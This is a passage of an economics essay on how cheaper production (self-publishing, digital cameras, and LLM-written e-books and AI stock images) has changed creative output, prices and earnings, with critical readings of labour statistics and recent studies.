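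Publishers had more success signing authors who had already found readers. Several have set up imprints to do this, including Bloom Books at Sourcebooks, which has produced a string of bestsellers. As with home-made songs, the firm can see at no cost whether an author's work attracts an audience before signing them.

### Amanda Hocking

Hocking, who worked with disabled people in Austin, Minnesota, had written a series of supernatural young-adult romances that agents and publishers turned down. In April 2010 she began selling them on the Kindle store, mostly for 99 cents to $2.99. Within a year she had sold about a million copies and earned about $2 million.

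In March 2011 St. Martin's Press, a division of Macmillan, one of the six largest publishers, won an auction for Amanda Hocking's next four books with a reported offer of more than $2 million. If she had self-published them at $2.99 a copy, she would have had to sell about 240,000 copies of each to earn as much. She had shown that she could, but the advance was guaranteed. She also said she wanted to spend her time writing rather than answering emails and looking for editors.

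St. Martin's also bought the rights to Hocking's earlier trilogy and reissued it in 2012. Under Waldfogel and Reimers's rule, those novels count as originally self-published even when St. Martin's was selling them, so some of the "self-published" books on the bestseller list were earning money for large publishers. The editors who rejected Hocking had misjudged her, which is the kind of mistake the random long tail depends on. The firms that had missed her could still buy her books once the mistake was obvious, but they had to pay a much larger advance than an unknown author would have received.

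### Authors' incomes

In early 2019 the Authors Guild, which campaigns for American writers, published an income survey and described a "crisis of epic proportions", particularly for literary authors. The median respondent had earned $6,080 from writing in 2017, compared with $10,500 in the Guild's figures for 2009.

The Guild sent the questionnaire to its members and distributed it through other writers' organizations and publishing platforms. About 5,000 published authors chose to reply, so the sample was not random. Writers worried about money may have been more likely to answer, and the Guild had an interest in a striking result. The later survey also reached well beyond the Guild's members, and the growth of self-publishing had meanwhile added many part-time authors, so the median could have fallen without any established author earning less.

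Bowker's 2022 survey gives some idea of how many newcomers wrote as a sideline. Just 22 percent of respondents considered themselves professional authors, and 11 percent also had books with a traditional publisher. The survey covered authors who had acquired ISBNs, so it left out those who published only on the Kindle without one.

Amazon says it paid authors more than $650 million in one recent year through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service that lets readers borrow e-books. It does not say how many authors shared the money. If 100,000 had split it evenly, each would have received about $6,500. But book sales are never that even, and a few thousand romance writers could be making a good living while the typical author earns very little.

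## Digital photography and creative work: evidence from labour statistics

Surveys of authors' incomes depend on who chooses to answer. The evidence on photographers is better because the US government has counted them and recorded their wages for decades. It has also published forecasts of their employment, often citing cheap cameras as a reason to expect slow growth or decline. Enough time has passed to check several of those forecasts.

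### The cost of one more picture

If a 24-exposure roll of film cost $10 to buy and develop, each picture cost about 42 cents, and the photographer did not see the result until days later. Digital cameras removed the delay and almost all of the cost. Automatic focus and exposure had already taken over some of the technical work on film cameras, and phones went further by merging several frames in poor light. A beginner could make up for some lack of skill by taking fifty pictures of a child blowing out candles and keeping the best one.

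The photo-sharing company 1000memories estimated in 2011 that people took about 57 billion photographs in 1990 and 86 billion in 2000, near the peak of film. A widely quoted estimate from the market-research firm InfoTrends put the total for 2017 at about 1.2 trillion. If the 1990s growth rate of roughly 4 percent a year had continued, the 2017 total would have been about 170 billion.

Analysts estimate the number of digital photographs by multiplying the number of people with a camera or phone by the number of pictures that each is thought to take. For 2011, 1000memories assumed that 2.5 billion people took 150 pictures each, which makes 375 billion. If the true average was 100, the total was only 250 billion. An error of that size can't explain a sevenfold gap from the trend. But an output flood concerns works that people release, and most of those pictures never left the owner's phone,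 so uploads are a better measure. Facebook said in 2013 that its users were adding 350 million photographs a day, or about 128 billion a year. One website was receiving more pictures than the whole world had taken on film in 2000, so photography passes the test for an output flood.

### Kodak and the film laboratories

Digital cameras removed the cost of film, paper and chemicals for each picture, and Kodak had made its money selling those supplies. Kodak knew about the technology early, since one of its engineers, Steven Sasson, built a digital camera in 1975. By the mid-2000s it was among the leading sellers of digital cameras in the United States, but customers who bought one no longer had to keep buying film. Kodak had about 145,000 employees in 1988 and about 17,000 when it filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012. Its Japanese rival Fujifilm also lost its film sales, but survived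 by expanding in other businesses, such as medical imaging and materials for flat screens.

Kodak was a very large craft supplier. Like recording studios, Kodak and film laboratories sold one stage of the work, which customers could now do themselves. The 2006–16 edition of *Photographers*, a page in the US government's career guide, the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, explains that photographers often sent colour film out for processing because it needed expensive equipment and exacting conditions. By May 2016, California had 3,520 photo-processing workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the guide. That was 0.22 for every thousand jobs, or 1.17 times the national rate, which implies about 26,000 nationwide. Fewer than that worked with film, because the Bureau's category includes people who process digital images.

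### Stock agencies

A stock agency licenses ready-made pictures to magazines, advertisers and other customers, and pays the photographer a commission. In the mid-2000s the traditional agencies still restricted who could sell through them. According to *Photographers*, applicants had to submit a sizable portfolio and, once accepted, usually had to supply many new pictures every year.

iStockphoto, which began in Canada in 2000 as an exchange among designers, let amateurs upload pictures and sold them for a few dollars or less. People called this microstock. In a 2006 article for *Wired*, the journalist Jeff Howe described a museum employee who was negotiating with the photographer Mark Harmel for about four pictures at $100 to $150 each. She then found iStockphoto and licensed 56 pictures there for about $1 each. The museum got 14 times as many pictures for about a tenth of the money, and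 Harmel got nothing. Harmel told Howe that he had made about $69,000 in 2000 from a stock portfolio of 100 pictures, and about $59,000 in 2005 from more than 1,000. That is one man's experience, but his income per picture had fallen by more than 90 percent.

Getty Images, one of the largest traditional agencies, bought iStockphoto for $50 million in February 2006. Its chief executive told Howe that if something was going to take business from Getty, Getty might as well own it. The purchase gave Getty a share of the cheap sales while it kept licensing expensive pictures to newspapers and advertisers. In 2012 the investment firm Carlyle bought control of Getty in a deal that valued it at $3.3 billion. Getty therefore did well out of microstock, even though at least some of the photographers who supplied it did not.

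The Bureau of Labor Statistics at first expected the internet to help freelance photographers. Its 2006–16 outlook for photographers argued that they would find it easier to sell directly to customers and would rely less on stock agencies. *Employment Outlook for Photographers*, a careers site's copy of the Bureau's 2016–26 text, says instead that online stock services might reduce demand for photographers, because anyone could now get pictures for a fee or subscription. The Bureau's 2024–34 edition, *Photographers*, repeats that argument and adds that smartphones may reduce the need for professionals.

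### Photographers' jobs and pay

The Bureau counts photographers in two ways. Its survey of employers covers only people on a payroll, while the count it uses for projections also includes the self-employed. The May 2004, May 2006 and May 2007 editions of *Occupational Employment and Wages* show payroll employment rising from 54,400 to 60,300 and then to 62,370, just before the recession. The later figures in the table come from the Bureau's surveys for 2016 and 2019 and from various editions of *Photographers*.

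| May of | Photographers on a payroll | Their median hourly pay | Median for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 60,300 | $12.58 | – |
| 2007 | 62,370 | $13.32 | – |
| 2010 | – | $14.00 | $16.27 |
| 2016 | 48,660 | $16.38 | – |
| 2019 | 50,620 | $17.44 | – |
| 2024 | – | $20.44 | $23.80 |

Payroll jobs for photographers fell by 22 percent between 2007 and 2016, partly because of the recession and the decline of newspapers. But their pay did not fall relative to other occupations. The median photographer on a payroll earned 86 percent of the median for all occupations in both 2010 and 2024. Photographers' median pay rose by 62 percent between May 2006 and May 2024, slightly more than the roughly 55 percent rise in consumer prices.

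These wage figures exclude the self-employed, who made up 66 percent of photographers in 2024. The self-employed are also the most exposed to competition from amateurs, since a couple planning a wedding can ask a friend with a good camera, but a school portrait company still needs staff. *Photographers* noted in the 2006–16 edition that self-employed photographers tended to earn less than salaried photographers, partly because more of the salaried worked full time. Steady wages among employees therefore don't show that photographers in general kept their incomes.

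*State of Photography 2022* (Pixley, Smith-Rodden and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough idea of what the others earn. It surveyed 1,325 photographers from at least 87 countries between December 2020 and April 2021. About half worked full time as photographers, and about half earned less than $40,000 a year after tax. Just under 30 percent earned less than $20,000. The survey reached people mainly through professional organizations, and it took place during the pandemic, when most events were cancelled. As Pixley and colleagues acknowledge, the sample does not necessarily represent the profession. No comparable earlier survey covered all kinds of photographer, so this one, like the surveys of authors, can't show a trend.

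### How good were the projections?

Each edition of the career guide projects employment ten years ahead. In the table, the totals include the self-employed.

| Projection | Jobs at the start | Projected change | Projected jobs at the end | What the Bureau later counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–16 | 122,000 | +10% | 135,000 | 147,300 in 2016 |
| 2010–20 | 139,500 | +13% | 156,900 | 151,200 in 2024 |
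| 2014–24 | 124,900 | +3% | about 129,000 | 151,200 in 2024 |
| 2016–26 | 147,300 | −8%, later −6% | about 138,000 | 151,200 in 2024 |

The 2016–26 projection for self-employed photographers has two figures because the Bureau of Labor Statistics made a mistake. Its *Corrected Self-Employment Estimates for 2016–26* (2018) explains that the error had pulled projections for self-employed workers too close to the average for all occupations. The original text, as copied in *Employment Outlook for Photographers*, projected 7 percent growth for self-employed photographers. By November 2018, after the correction, *The State of Photography as a Career* (2018), an article from the American nature photographers' association NANPA, was reporting projected growth of 12 percent for the self-employed and a fall of 6 percent for photographers overall.

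Even the corrected projection now looks too low. The Bureau expected about 138,000 jobs in 2026, but in 2024 it counted 151,200, or 9 percent more. It underestimated payroll jobs and overestimated self-employment. In 2016, about 47,000 photographers were on a payroll and about 100,000 were self-employed. For the total to fall by 6 percent while self-employment grew by 12 percent, payroll jobs had to fall by more than 40 percent, to about 26,000. In 2024 there were still about 51,000 payroll jobs, and self-employment, which was projected to reach 112,000, was still about 100,000.

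The Bureau projected that payroll jobs would keep declining because it expected companies to go on replacing staff photographers with freelancers, as they had for almost a decade. The decline stopped at about the time the Bureau made this projection.

Cheaper digital cameras can either raise or lower employment among photographers, because amateurs take work from photographers when they shoot weddings for free but join the occupation when they start charging. The Bureau's 2010–20 edition of *Photographers* (2012) listed the falling cost of digital cameras and the growing number of amateurs as limits on growth, and projected a 13 percent increase in employment. The 2016–26 edition gave the same two reasons for a projected decrease of 8 percent. In the 2024–34 edition, the Bureau projected a 2 percent increase overall and expected self-employment to grow because more amateurs and hobbyists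 were entering the occupation.

Projections in other editions varied just as much, though cameras changed much less over the same years. Vault, a careers site, gives a projected fall of 6 percent for the decade to 2028, and Roadtrip Nation's *Photographers* gives a fall of 3.6 percent for the decade to 2029. Two years later, according to the copy on Truity, the Bureau projected a rise of 9 percent, partly because it expected a recovery from the 2020 recession.

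The counts are also unreliable. The total fell from 139,500 in 2010 to 124,900 in 2014, then rose 18 percent in two years. The number of working photographers probably didn't change that much. The Bureau counts the self-employed using a household survey that reaches few photographers each year, so a handful of answers can move the total by thousands. An earlier edition, which Edinformatics reproduces, put the total at 129,000 in 2004. Over the next two years the count fell by 7,000, even though payroll jobs rose by 6,000.

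The definitions also changed in 2008, when the projections stopped including second jobs, according to *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' review of its 2006–16 projections. The 2006 total includes people who took pictures as a sideline and the 2016 total does not, so the real increase was probably larger than the 21 percent in the table.

Employment of photographers was not unusually hard to forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected average growth of 10.4 percent across all occupations from 2006 to 2016, but actual growth was 3.6 percent, because the Bureau assumes full employment and the recession intervened. It correctly predicted whether an occupation would grow or shrink 78 percent of the time. For 2014–24 it projected too little growth, an average of 6.5 percent against an actual 12.9 percent, according to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*.

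The Bureau also compares its projections with those of a naive model, which assumes that each occupation will keep its current share of all jobs. For 2014–24, the Bureau's projections were more accurate across occupations as a whole, but the naive model was more accurate for the group that includes photographers, writers, musicians and designers. Its error in that group's share of employment was 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.06 for the Bureau. Both errors are small, but detailed reasoning about digital technology and the media did not improve the forecast for that group.

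The forecast for newspapers seems to have been more accurate. The Bureau expected photographers' jobs in newspaper publishing to fall by 30 percent between 2010 and 2020. Publishers of newspapers, magazines and books employed about 3 percent of photographers in 2010 and 2 percent in 2016, implying a fall from roughly 4,200 to 2,900, though the rounded shares leave a wide margin of error. These were among the better-paid jobs. In 2016 the median photographer in publishing earned $19.72 an hour, against $14.43 in photographic services, which includes portrait studios. Publishers were also losing readers and advertising, so cheap cameras explain only part of the fall.

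### More creative workers, lower average earnings

To see whether other creative workers had similar experiences, Waldfogel used two sources that count people rather than firms. The American Community Survey sends questions on occupations and incomes to about 3 million addresses a year. Tax records cover businesses with no employees and at least $1,000 in receipts, most of which are self-employed individuals.

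He first checked whether these sources could detect a change already known to have happened, the growth of Uber. Uber's revenue rose from $0.1 billion in 2013 to $6.5 billion in 2016, and the number of taxi and limousine businesses without employees rose from about 200,000 to about 700,000 over the same period. The sources can therefore detect a rapid increase in self-employed workers.

In the survey, all four creative occupations that Waldfogel could follow grew between 2000 and 2016.

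| Occupation | 2000 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Actors, producers and directors | 200,000 | nearly 300,000 |
| Musicians and singers | 200,000 | almost 280,000 |
| Writers and authors | under 200,000 | over 300,000 |
| Photographers | 150,000 | nearly 250,000 |

The number of writers jumped in 2012, when self-publishing on the Kindle was booming. The survey's count of photographers is about 100,000 higher than the Bureau's 147,300 for 2016. The survey records a person's most recent occupation even if they are out of work, which may explain part of the difference, but a gap this large also suggests that whether many people report being photographers depends on how they are asked.

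Total earnings rose for actors, musicians and writers, but not for photographers. Average earnings fell in all four occupations. If photographers' total earnings stayed level while their number grew by two-thirds, their average earnings fell by about 40 percent.

Tax records show a similar pattern for other creative work. Waldfogel's totals exclude photographic studios, which have a separate code in the records. The number of self-employed artists, writers, performers, musicians, film-makers and publishers roughly doubled between 1997 and 2016, from half a million to a million. Their combined receipts rose from about $16 billion to $24 billion after inflation. Average receipts fell from $30,000 to about $24,000 by 2009 and then stayed there.

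As in the surveys of authors, part-time newcomers can lower average earnings even if no established worker earns less. Waldfogel thinks something like this happened, because earnings at the top and middle of each occupation were stable while those near the bottom fell substantially.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. If all the newcomers had joined at the bottom, the median would have fallen too. For example, if 100,000 lower earners join 150,000 photographers, the median moves from the 75,000th-highest earner to the 125,000th, who was near the bottom of the original group. A stable median therefore suggests either that many newcomers earned as much as established workers, or that established workers' earnings rose. Waldfogel's charts also use a logarithmic scale, on which a loss of a fifth or a quarter can look small. The tax figures raise another difficulty, because the number of self-employed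 creative workers kept growing after 2009 but their average receipts stopped falling.

Part-time newcomers probably explain some of the decline, but neither source shows how much, because both collect new data each year without following the same people. Measuring this would require, for example, tracking everyone who earned a living from photography in 2000 and checking what they earned in 2010.

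### Work that firms do not employ

The Economic Census, which the US government carries out every five years, gives a much gloomier picture. Waldfogel reports the following job counts from it.

| Industry | 2002 | 2007 | 2012 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book publishers | 97,080 | 104,564 | 72,329 | 74,645 |
| Film and video | 271,225 | 308,740 | 280,679 | 316,612 |
| Sound recording | 31,923 | 27,067 | 23,818 | 24,369 |
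| Recording studios (part of sound recording) | 6,150 | 6,566 | 6,311 | 5,421 |

Book publishers cut almost a third of their jobs between 2007 and 2012, a period that included both the Kindle and a deep recession, and employment then stabilized. Recording studios had slightly more jobs in 2012 than in 2002, despite GarageBand and the closures of famous studios, and lost jobs only afterwards. After inflation, revenue across sound recording fell from $20.9 billion to $13.5 billion, while studio revenue held at about $0.9 billion.

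In the census, books and music appeared to be shrinking while the number of new titles and songs was growing rapidly, because the census counts only work done inside firms. If a publisher lays off a cover designer who then sells covers to self-published novelists, the census shows one fewer job and the tax records show one more business.

Counts of payroll jobs miss much of this work. Between 1999 and 2016, the number of independent artists, writers and performers with no employees rose by 367,394, while firms in the same category added 9,752 jobs. In sound recording, the number of self-employed people grew by 14,239 and jobs in firms fell by 265. By 2016, more people in that industry worked for themselves than on its payrolls. However, many of the self-employed may work only a few hours a week, and a payroll job usually brings a regular wage, so one new business does not make up for one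 lost job.

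## Books since ChatGPT: evidence from Amazon's catalogue

LLMs make writing itself cheaper, and economists have studied the effects most closely in Amazon's e-book store. Reimers and Waldfogel issued three versions of their study in 2026. Their counts of new books barely changed between versions, but their estimate of what readers gained fell from 25–50 percent in January to 7 percent in May. In the latest version, they describe the gain only as modest.

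### How many new books

By late 2025 Amazon's store was gaining more than 300,000 new e-books a month, three times the steady 100,000 or so that Reimers and Waldfogel counted before mid-2022. Annual additions rose less, from 1.29 million in 2022 to 3.08 million in 2025, or 2.4 times. They grew 37 percent in 2023, 5 percent in 2024 and 67 percent in 2025.

Some of the rise came before ChatGPT. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, NBER's summary of the study it issued, puts monthly releases at 80,000 to 100,000 until mid-2021 and about 120,000 by late 2022. Even if releases had kept growing by a fifth a year, a generous reading of that trend, they would have reached only about 200,000 a month by late 2025. The increase therefore counts as an output flood, though a smaller one than the tripling suggests.

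The number of new titles grew most in practical non-fiction. The travel category had nine times as many new titles in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022. Sports and outdoors had seven times as many, and self-help five times. Romance roughly tripled, while literature and fiction grew by only 30 percent.

Reimers and Waldfogel at first described the flood of new books as largely confined to Amazon, because the number of new ISBNs fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. That evidence is now out of date. According to Publishers Weekly, self-published ISBNs fell by 3.5 percent in 2024, then rose by 38.7 percent in 2025 to 3.5 million. Growth on Amazon also nearly paused in 2024 and surged in 2025. Bowker's Andrew Kovacs suggested that new tools for authors were one cause. He also mentioned that it has become easy to issue one title in several formats, which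 inflates the count.

### Finding AI text

To find out how many of the new books came from LLMs, Reimers and Waldfogel drew a random sample of more than 330,000 e-books, with 160 from each of Amazon's 30 categories in each month. They weighted it to represent the ten million published between 2020 and 2025. For 48,193 of these books, they ran the first 1,000 words through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a passage. They counted a book as an AI book unless Pangram classified the passage as entirely human, so mixed passages counted as AI, but only about 5 percent of passages were mixed.

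The last two columns of the table apply simple arithmetic to their annual figures.

| Year | New e-books | Share with AI text | Share expected if AI caused all growth since 2022 | Books without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | near zero | – | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 27% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 30% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 58% | 1.45 million |

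The number of books without AI text hardly changed, so AI books account for nearly all of the growth.

A detector can mistake human writing for AI writing, or miss AI writing. Pangram seems to make the first error rarely, since it found almost no AI writing in books from 2020 to 2022, when few people had access to an LLM. The close match between the two percentage columns also suggests that the total is about right. Pangram's maker helped Reimers and Waldfogel use the tool, but neither check relies on the maker's claims about its accuracy.

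AI text that Pangram missed is harder to rule out. Authors are most likely to polish the first 1,000 words of a book. In a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 45 percent were using AI to help with their work. Yet Pangram found AI text in only about 10 percent of later books by authors who had published before 2023. Some of those surveyed may use AI only for plotting or advertising, and others may rewrite its drafts so thoroughly that Pangram cannot detect them. The share of books that involved AI is therefore probably at least as high as the share with detectable AI text.

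### Ratings, ranks and stars

Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for most of these books, so they used the number of readers who had rated each one. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, they recorded every book's count on 6 February and again on 5 April 2026, worked out how fast counts grow at each age, and projected each book's total to six years after release.

Ratings are an imperfect measure of sales. For Amazon e-books published between 2017 and 2020, the correlation between ratings and sales (on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect match) was nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months. That test used sales up to mid-2022, so it can't show whether readers rate AI books as readily as others. More than half of the sampled books had no ratings, and Reimers and Waldfogel assigned these a small estimated number. The projection also assumes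 that a book from 2025 will keep finding readers as older books did, which may not hold if new releases now make books harder to find sooner.

Average usage per book was stable until 2022 and then fell. Because readers might have been rating fewer books, Reimers and Waldfogel compared the quarter of categories that grew fastest with the rest, and found that usage per book fell further in the fast-growing ones. Across all categories, a 10 percent increase in releases was associated with about 6 percent fewer ratings per book. Fast-growing categories such as travel and self-help may have changed in other ways too, but an influx of weaker books would produce this pattern.

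Reimers and Waldfogel ranked the books in each category and month and compared how well the book at a given rank did (its "kth-best quality"). In the January version of their paper, more releases made no detectable difference to the top 100, but the books below them did better than before. The May version puts the cutoff at 200, perhaps only because it groups ranks in wider bands. Beyond about rank 600, 10 percent more releases went with roughly 12 percent more ratings at the same rank. These books sell modestly, and Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the median book sells 686 copies in five years at rank 100 and 57 at rank 1,000.

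AI detection supports the same account. AI books received 61 percent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. They also had worse sales ranks, which don't depend on readers leaving ratings, and scored about 0.2 stars lower. Average quality therefore fell by every available measure, which is strong evidence of quality dilution if popularity and reader satisfaction count as quality.

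Star ratings may miss some of what readers dislike. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, used an LLM to score 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Overall, 4.4 percent of the reviews accused the book of being AI-written, but the share was 35 percent (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI. Half of the critical reviews of the most suspected book mentioned AI authorship, yet it had a rating of 4.1 stars. Most people detect AI text barely better than chance, so some reviewers may have used "AI-generated" as an insult for a dull book. Dibia also found more concrete complaints, including one about an author who did not seem to exist.

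### Who uses AI

Books may be weak because of AI or because of the people who choose to use it. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 e-books released between 2008 and 2025 in eight small subcategories, including economics, US travel and mysteries with women detectives. This let them follow individual authors. They ran the detector on 9,120 of the books released from 2023 onwards.

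More than 40 percent of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, about four times the share for returning authors. Returning authors used AI less if their earlier books had done well.

In 2025, AI books in these subcategories had 78 percent fewer ratings than other books. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared each author's AI books with the same author's other books, the gap shrank to 29 percent. Most of the original gap therefore comes from differences between authors. The rest is not necessarily caused by AI, since authors might use it for the projects they care about least.

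The overall gap between AI books and others narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel think better software explains part of this, because authors who had released several AI books did not do noticeably better with the next one. But the gap between AI books and other books by the same author narrowed only from 35 to 29 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

### What readers gained

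The three versions measure the gain in consumer surplus, and the first two ask different questions.

| Version | Comparison | Estimated gain for readers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | All books made as in 2023–25, against all books made as in 2020–22 | 21% with the actual number of releases, 24% if output doubled, 53% if it tripled |
| May 2026 | Each year's new books, with and without the AI books | 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024, 7.2% for 2025 |
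| Latest | AI books' contribution | "only modestly" |

The January estimate of "a quarter to a half" came from the doubling and tripling scenarios. To simulate a tripling, Reimers and Waldfogel drew books at random from everything released between 2023 and 2025. About six in ten of those books contain no AI text, so the simulation multiplied the successful human-written books along with the AI ones. The actual number of human-written books barely rose. The January method also attributed every difference between the two periods to LLMs, including about 400,000 extra books without AI text.

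For the May version, Reimers and Waldfogel used AI detection to run a more direct test. They removed the AI books from each year's releases and calculated how much less the remaining books were worth to readers. By this estimate, AI books made the 2025 releases worth 9.8 percent more to readers if books are poor substitutes for one another, and 3.2 percent more if they are close substitutes.

Even the lower figures may overstate the gain from AI, because removing the AI books assumes that nobody would have written any of them by hand and that human authors would have released the same books either way. If AI displaced some human-written books, the true gain is smaller. The percentages also cover only that year's new releases. Most readers can choose from millions of older books too, so the gain would be smaller still as a share of everything available to them.

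*AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), the latest version, replaces "Quality" in the title with "Usage", which describes the data better. The direction of the result is the same in all three versions, but the latest abstract gives no percentage for the gain, and Reimers and Waldfogel have abandoned their earlier figure of a quarter to a half.

### Established authors

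Their account of established authors changed too. In January they reported that authors who had started before 2023 were releasing more books than before, and that much of the benefit to readers came from these authors. In May they concluded that AI had not displaced established authors. The latest version adds that these authors' output of books without AI text has stayed stable, so the extra books are ones that contain AI text.

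Counting releases is a poor way to tell whether authors are losing income, because someone whose sales fall in 2024 may still publish two more novels that were already under way. Scribes' output peaked almost twenty years after Gutenberg, so three years of steady releases are weak evidence that authors are safe.

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked daily sales of 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, an AI-text detector. About 63 percent had no detectable AI text, 17 percent had some, and 20 percent had AI text in more than a quarter of the book. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text.

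The AI-heavy books made up a fifth of the titles but only 12 percent of early sales. But their share of all sales in the sample rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one brought in $643,000 in its first year, before Amazon's cut.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that by early 2026 the number of books selling in a quarter had grown 19-fold while revenue had grown ninefold, so revenue per selling book had more than halved. Much of that drop would have happened without AI. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so every book was new in the sample's first quarter, but three years later most were past their best sales. Even if the same number of books had come out every quarter, the sample would have grown 13-fold.

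Their fairer test compares every book over the same period, from its first pre-order to 90 days after release. Average revenue per book rose in 2024 but fell below its 2023 level in 2025. Among books with no AI text, it was lower in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. This is the best evidence so far that human authors are losing money to the influx of AI books. If weaker authors tend to adopt AI, as Reimers and Waldfogel found, the authors left in the no-AI group should have been stronger on average, and the group's average revenue should have risen.

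The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where revenue per book without AI text rose by 35 percent. AI had spread least in that group, so Chakrabarty and colleagues think a general slump is unlikely to explain the losses elsewhere. But one group of genres is a weak basis for comparison, and readers may just have developed a taste for fantasy. Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons "associational", meaning that the comparisons can't prove AI books caused the losses. *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, has a less cautious headline, which describes the flood as coming "at the expense of paychecks for human authors".

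The data have other limits. The "top 25" lists on which AI-heavy books gained ground rank only the sampled novels, not everything on Amazon. Revenue is calculated as copies multiplied by price, but some copies are Kindle Unlimited loans, for which the reader pays no separate price. A large publisher supplied the sales data, and publishers have an interest in showing that AI harms the market for books.

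Chakrabarty and colleagues use "dilution" to mean the fall in revenue per book, as judges do in copyright cases. This differs from quality dilution, because revenue per book could fall even if every new book were excellent.

Reimers and Waldfogel, by contrast, found that usage of human-written books stayed roughly constant through 2025. Both results can be right, because Reimers and Waldfogel covered every kind of e-book, including those from traditional publishers. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked only at self-published genre fiction, where a new AI romance is a close substitute for a human one. Also, if new books now sell for a shorter time, the change would appear in early sales sooner than in ratings projected over six years.

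Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured originality, which ratings and sales don't capture. They calculated how much of each book consists of rare phrases, meaning phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five other books and nowhere in a very large sample of the web. The share was 41.6 percent for the 200 top-earning AI-heavy books, 37.2 percent for the 200 top-earning books with no AI text, and 19.1 percent for 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. By this measure, the popular self-published novels with no AI text were much closer to the AI-heavy books than to the prize novels.

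### Amazon's response

Since September 2023 Amazon has required authors to tell it if their books contain AI-generated text, images or translations, even if heavily edited. Authors who used AI only to improve their own work need not say so. Amazon does not pass this information on to buyers. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compares archived copies of the rule with the current page and finds the same wording. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in how strict the rule appears.

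Amazon has instead tightened the limit on how many books one person can upload, which it set at three a day in 2023. Holloway (2026), in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*, reports that in 2025 Amazon introduced a limit of ten titles, which it cut to two titles per format per week from 21 September 2026. Amazon said it wanted to maintain a good experience for authors and did not mention AI, but Holloway thinks AI books are plainly the reason.

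A cap of two titles a week still allows 104 a year, so it affects only the most prolific producers. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the tenth most prolific author in their eight subcategories released about 20 books a year until 2022 and more than 100 in 2025. One author who first published in 2024 or 2025 already had 456 titles, with 37 ratings in total. Stopping that author would remove a lot of clutter but make almost no difference to what people read. The cap doesn't affect someone who releases one AI novel a month, but it could delay an established author reissuing many old books.

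Rakuten Kobo, a rival e-book store, went further and turned down 45 percent of the titles submitted to it, according to Holloway, partly to give its staff more time for human authors. Such a store acts as a gatekeeper again and will sometimes reject a good book. Traditional publishers can make the opposite mistake. In 2026 Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an outside analysis found that it was largely AI-generated.

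## Images and music since generative AI: evidence from marketplaces and streaming services

Amazon accepts AI books in every part of its store, so researchers have no group of books closed to AI to use as a comparison. One large stock image agency let AI images into most of its catalogue but kept them out of one part, which makes that kind of comparison possible.

### A stock agency that let AI images in

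Goldberg and Lam tested their model of a stock-image site on data from a real one, which holds almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers subscribe, and an artist gets a third of the fee for each picture a buyer uses, or about $1 on a plan that offers ten pictures for $30. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images, and the rule took effect six months later. Artists had to label them, and the site suspended the accounts of people it caught lying. It continued to ban AI images of real brands, mainly because of copyright.

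Goldberg and Lam collected 3.3 million images from 1,841 narrow search terms. Of these terms, 395 were brands, such as Starbucks, and the rest were terms open to AI, such as "tennis ball". Their difference-in-differences analysis compared the change in the terms open to AI with the change in the brand terms over the same months. This should cancel out anything that affected the whole site, such as a slump in advertising.

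The table's 2025 figures come from their paper, with its logarithms converted to percentages. The 2026 figures come from Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, the abstract of a talk on a newer version of the study. "Human-made" means made without generative AI.

| Effect of admitting AI images | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
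| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
| Artists uploading human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| Sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

Sales of human-made images fell more steeply than the number of new ones, so each remaining image was less likely to sell. This is good evidence that buyers were choosing AI images in place of human-made ones.

The growth in total sales is less certain. Goldberg and Lam knew whether an image had ever sold, but not when, so they assumed that every sale came in the first month. When they spread the sales over later months, the estimated growth in total sales fell from 48 to 13 percent, while the loss for human-made images barely changed, at 34 percent. When they compared only search terms that had looked similar beforehand, total sales grew by 26 percent and sales of human-made images fell by 38 percent.

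The absolute numbers are modest too. Before the change, the average search term that was later opened to AI images gained 37 new images a month, of which 8 sold. Admitting AI images added about 53 images and 3.4 sales, or one extra sale for every 16 extra images, and the sales estimate is only just distinguishable from zero.

### Quality and variety

To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam used images from before the change to train a program that predicts from an image's content whether it will sell. Given one image that sold and one that didn't, the program scores the one that sold higher 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

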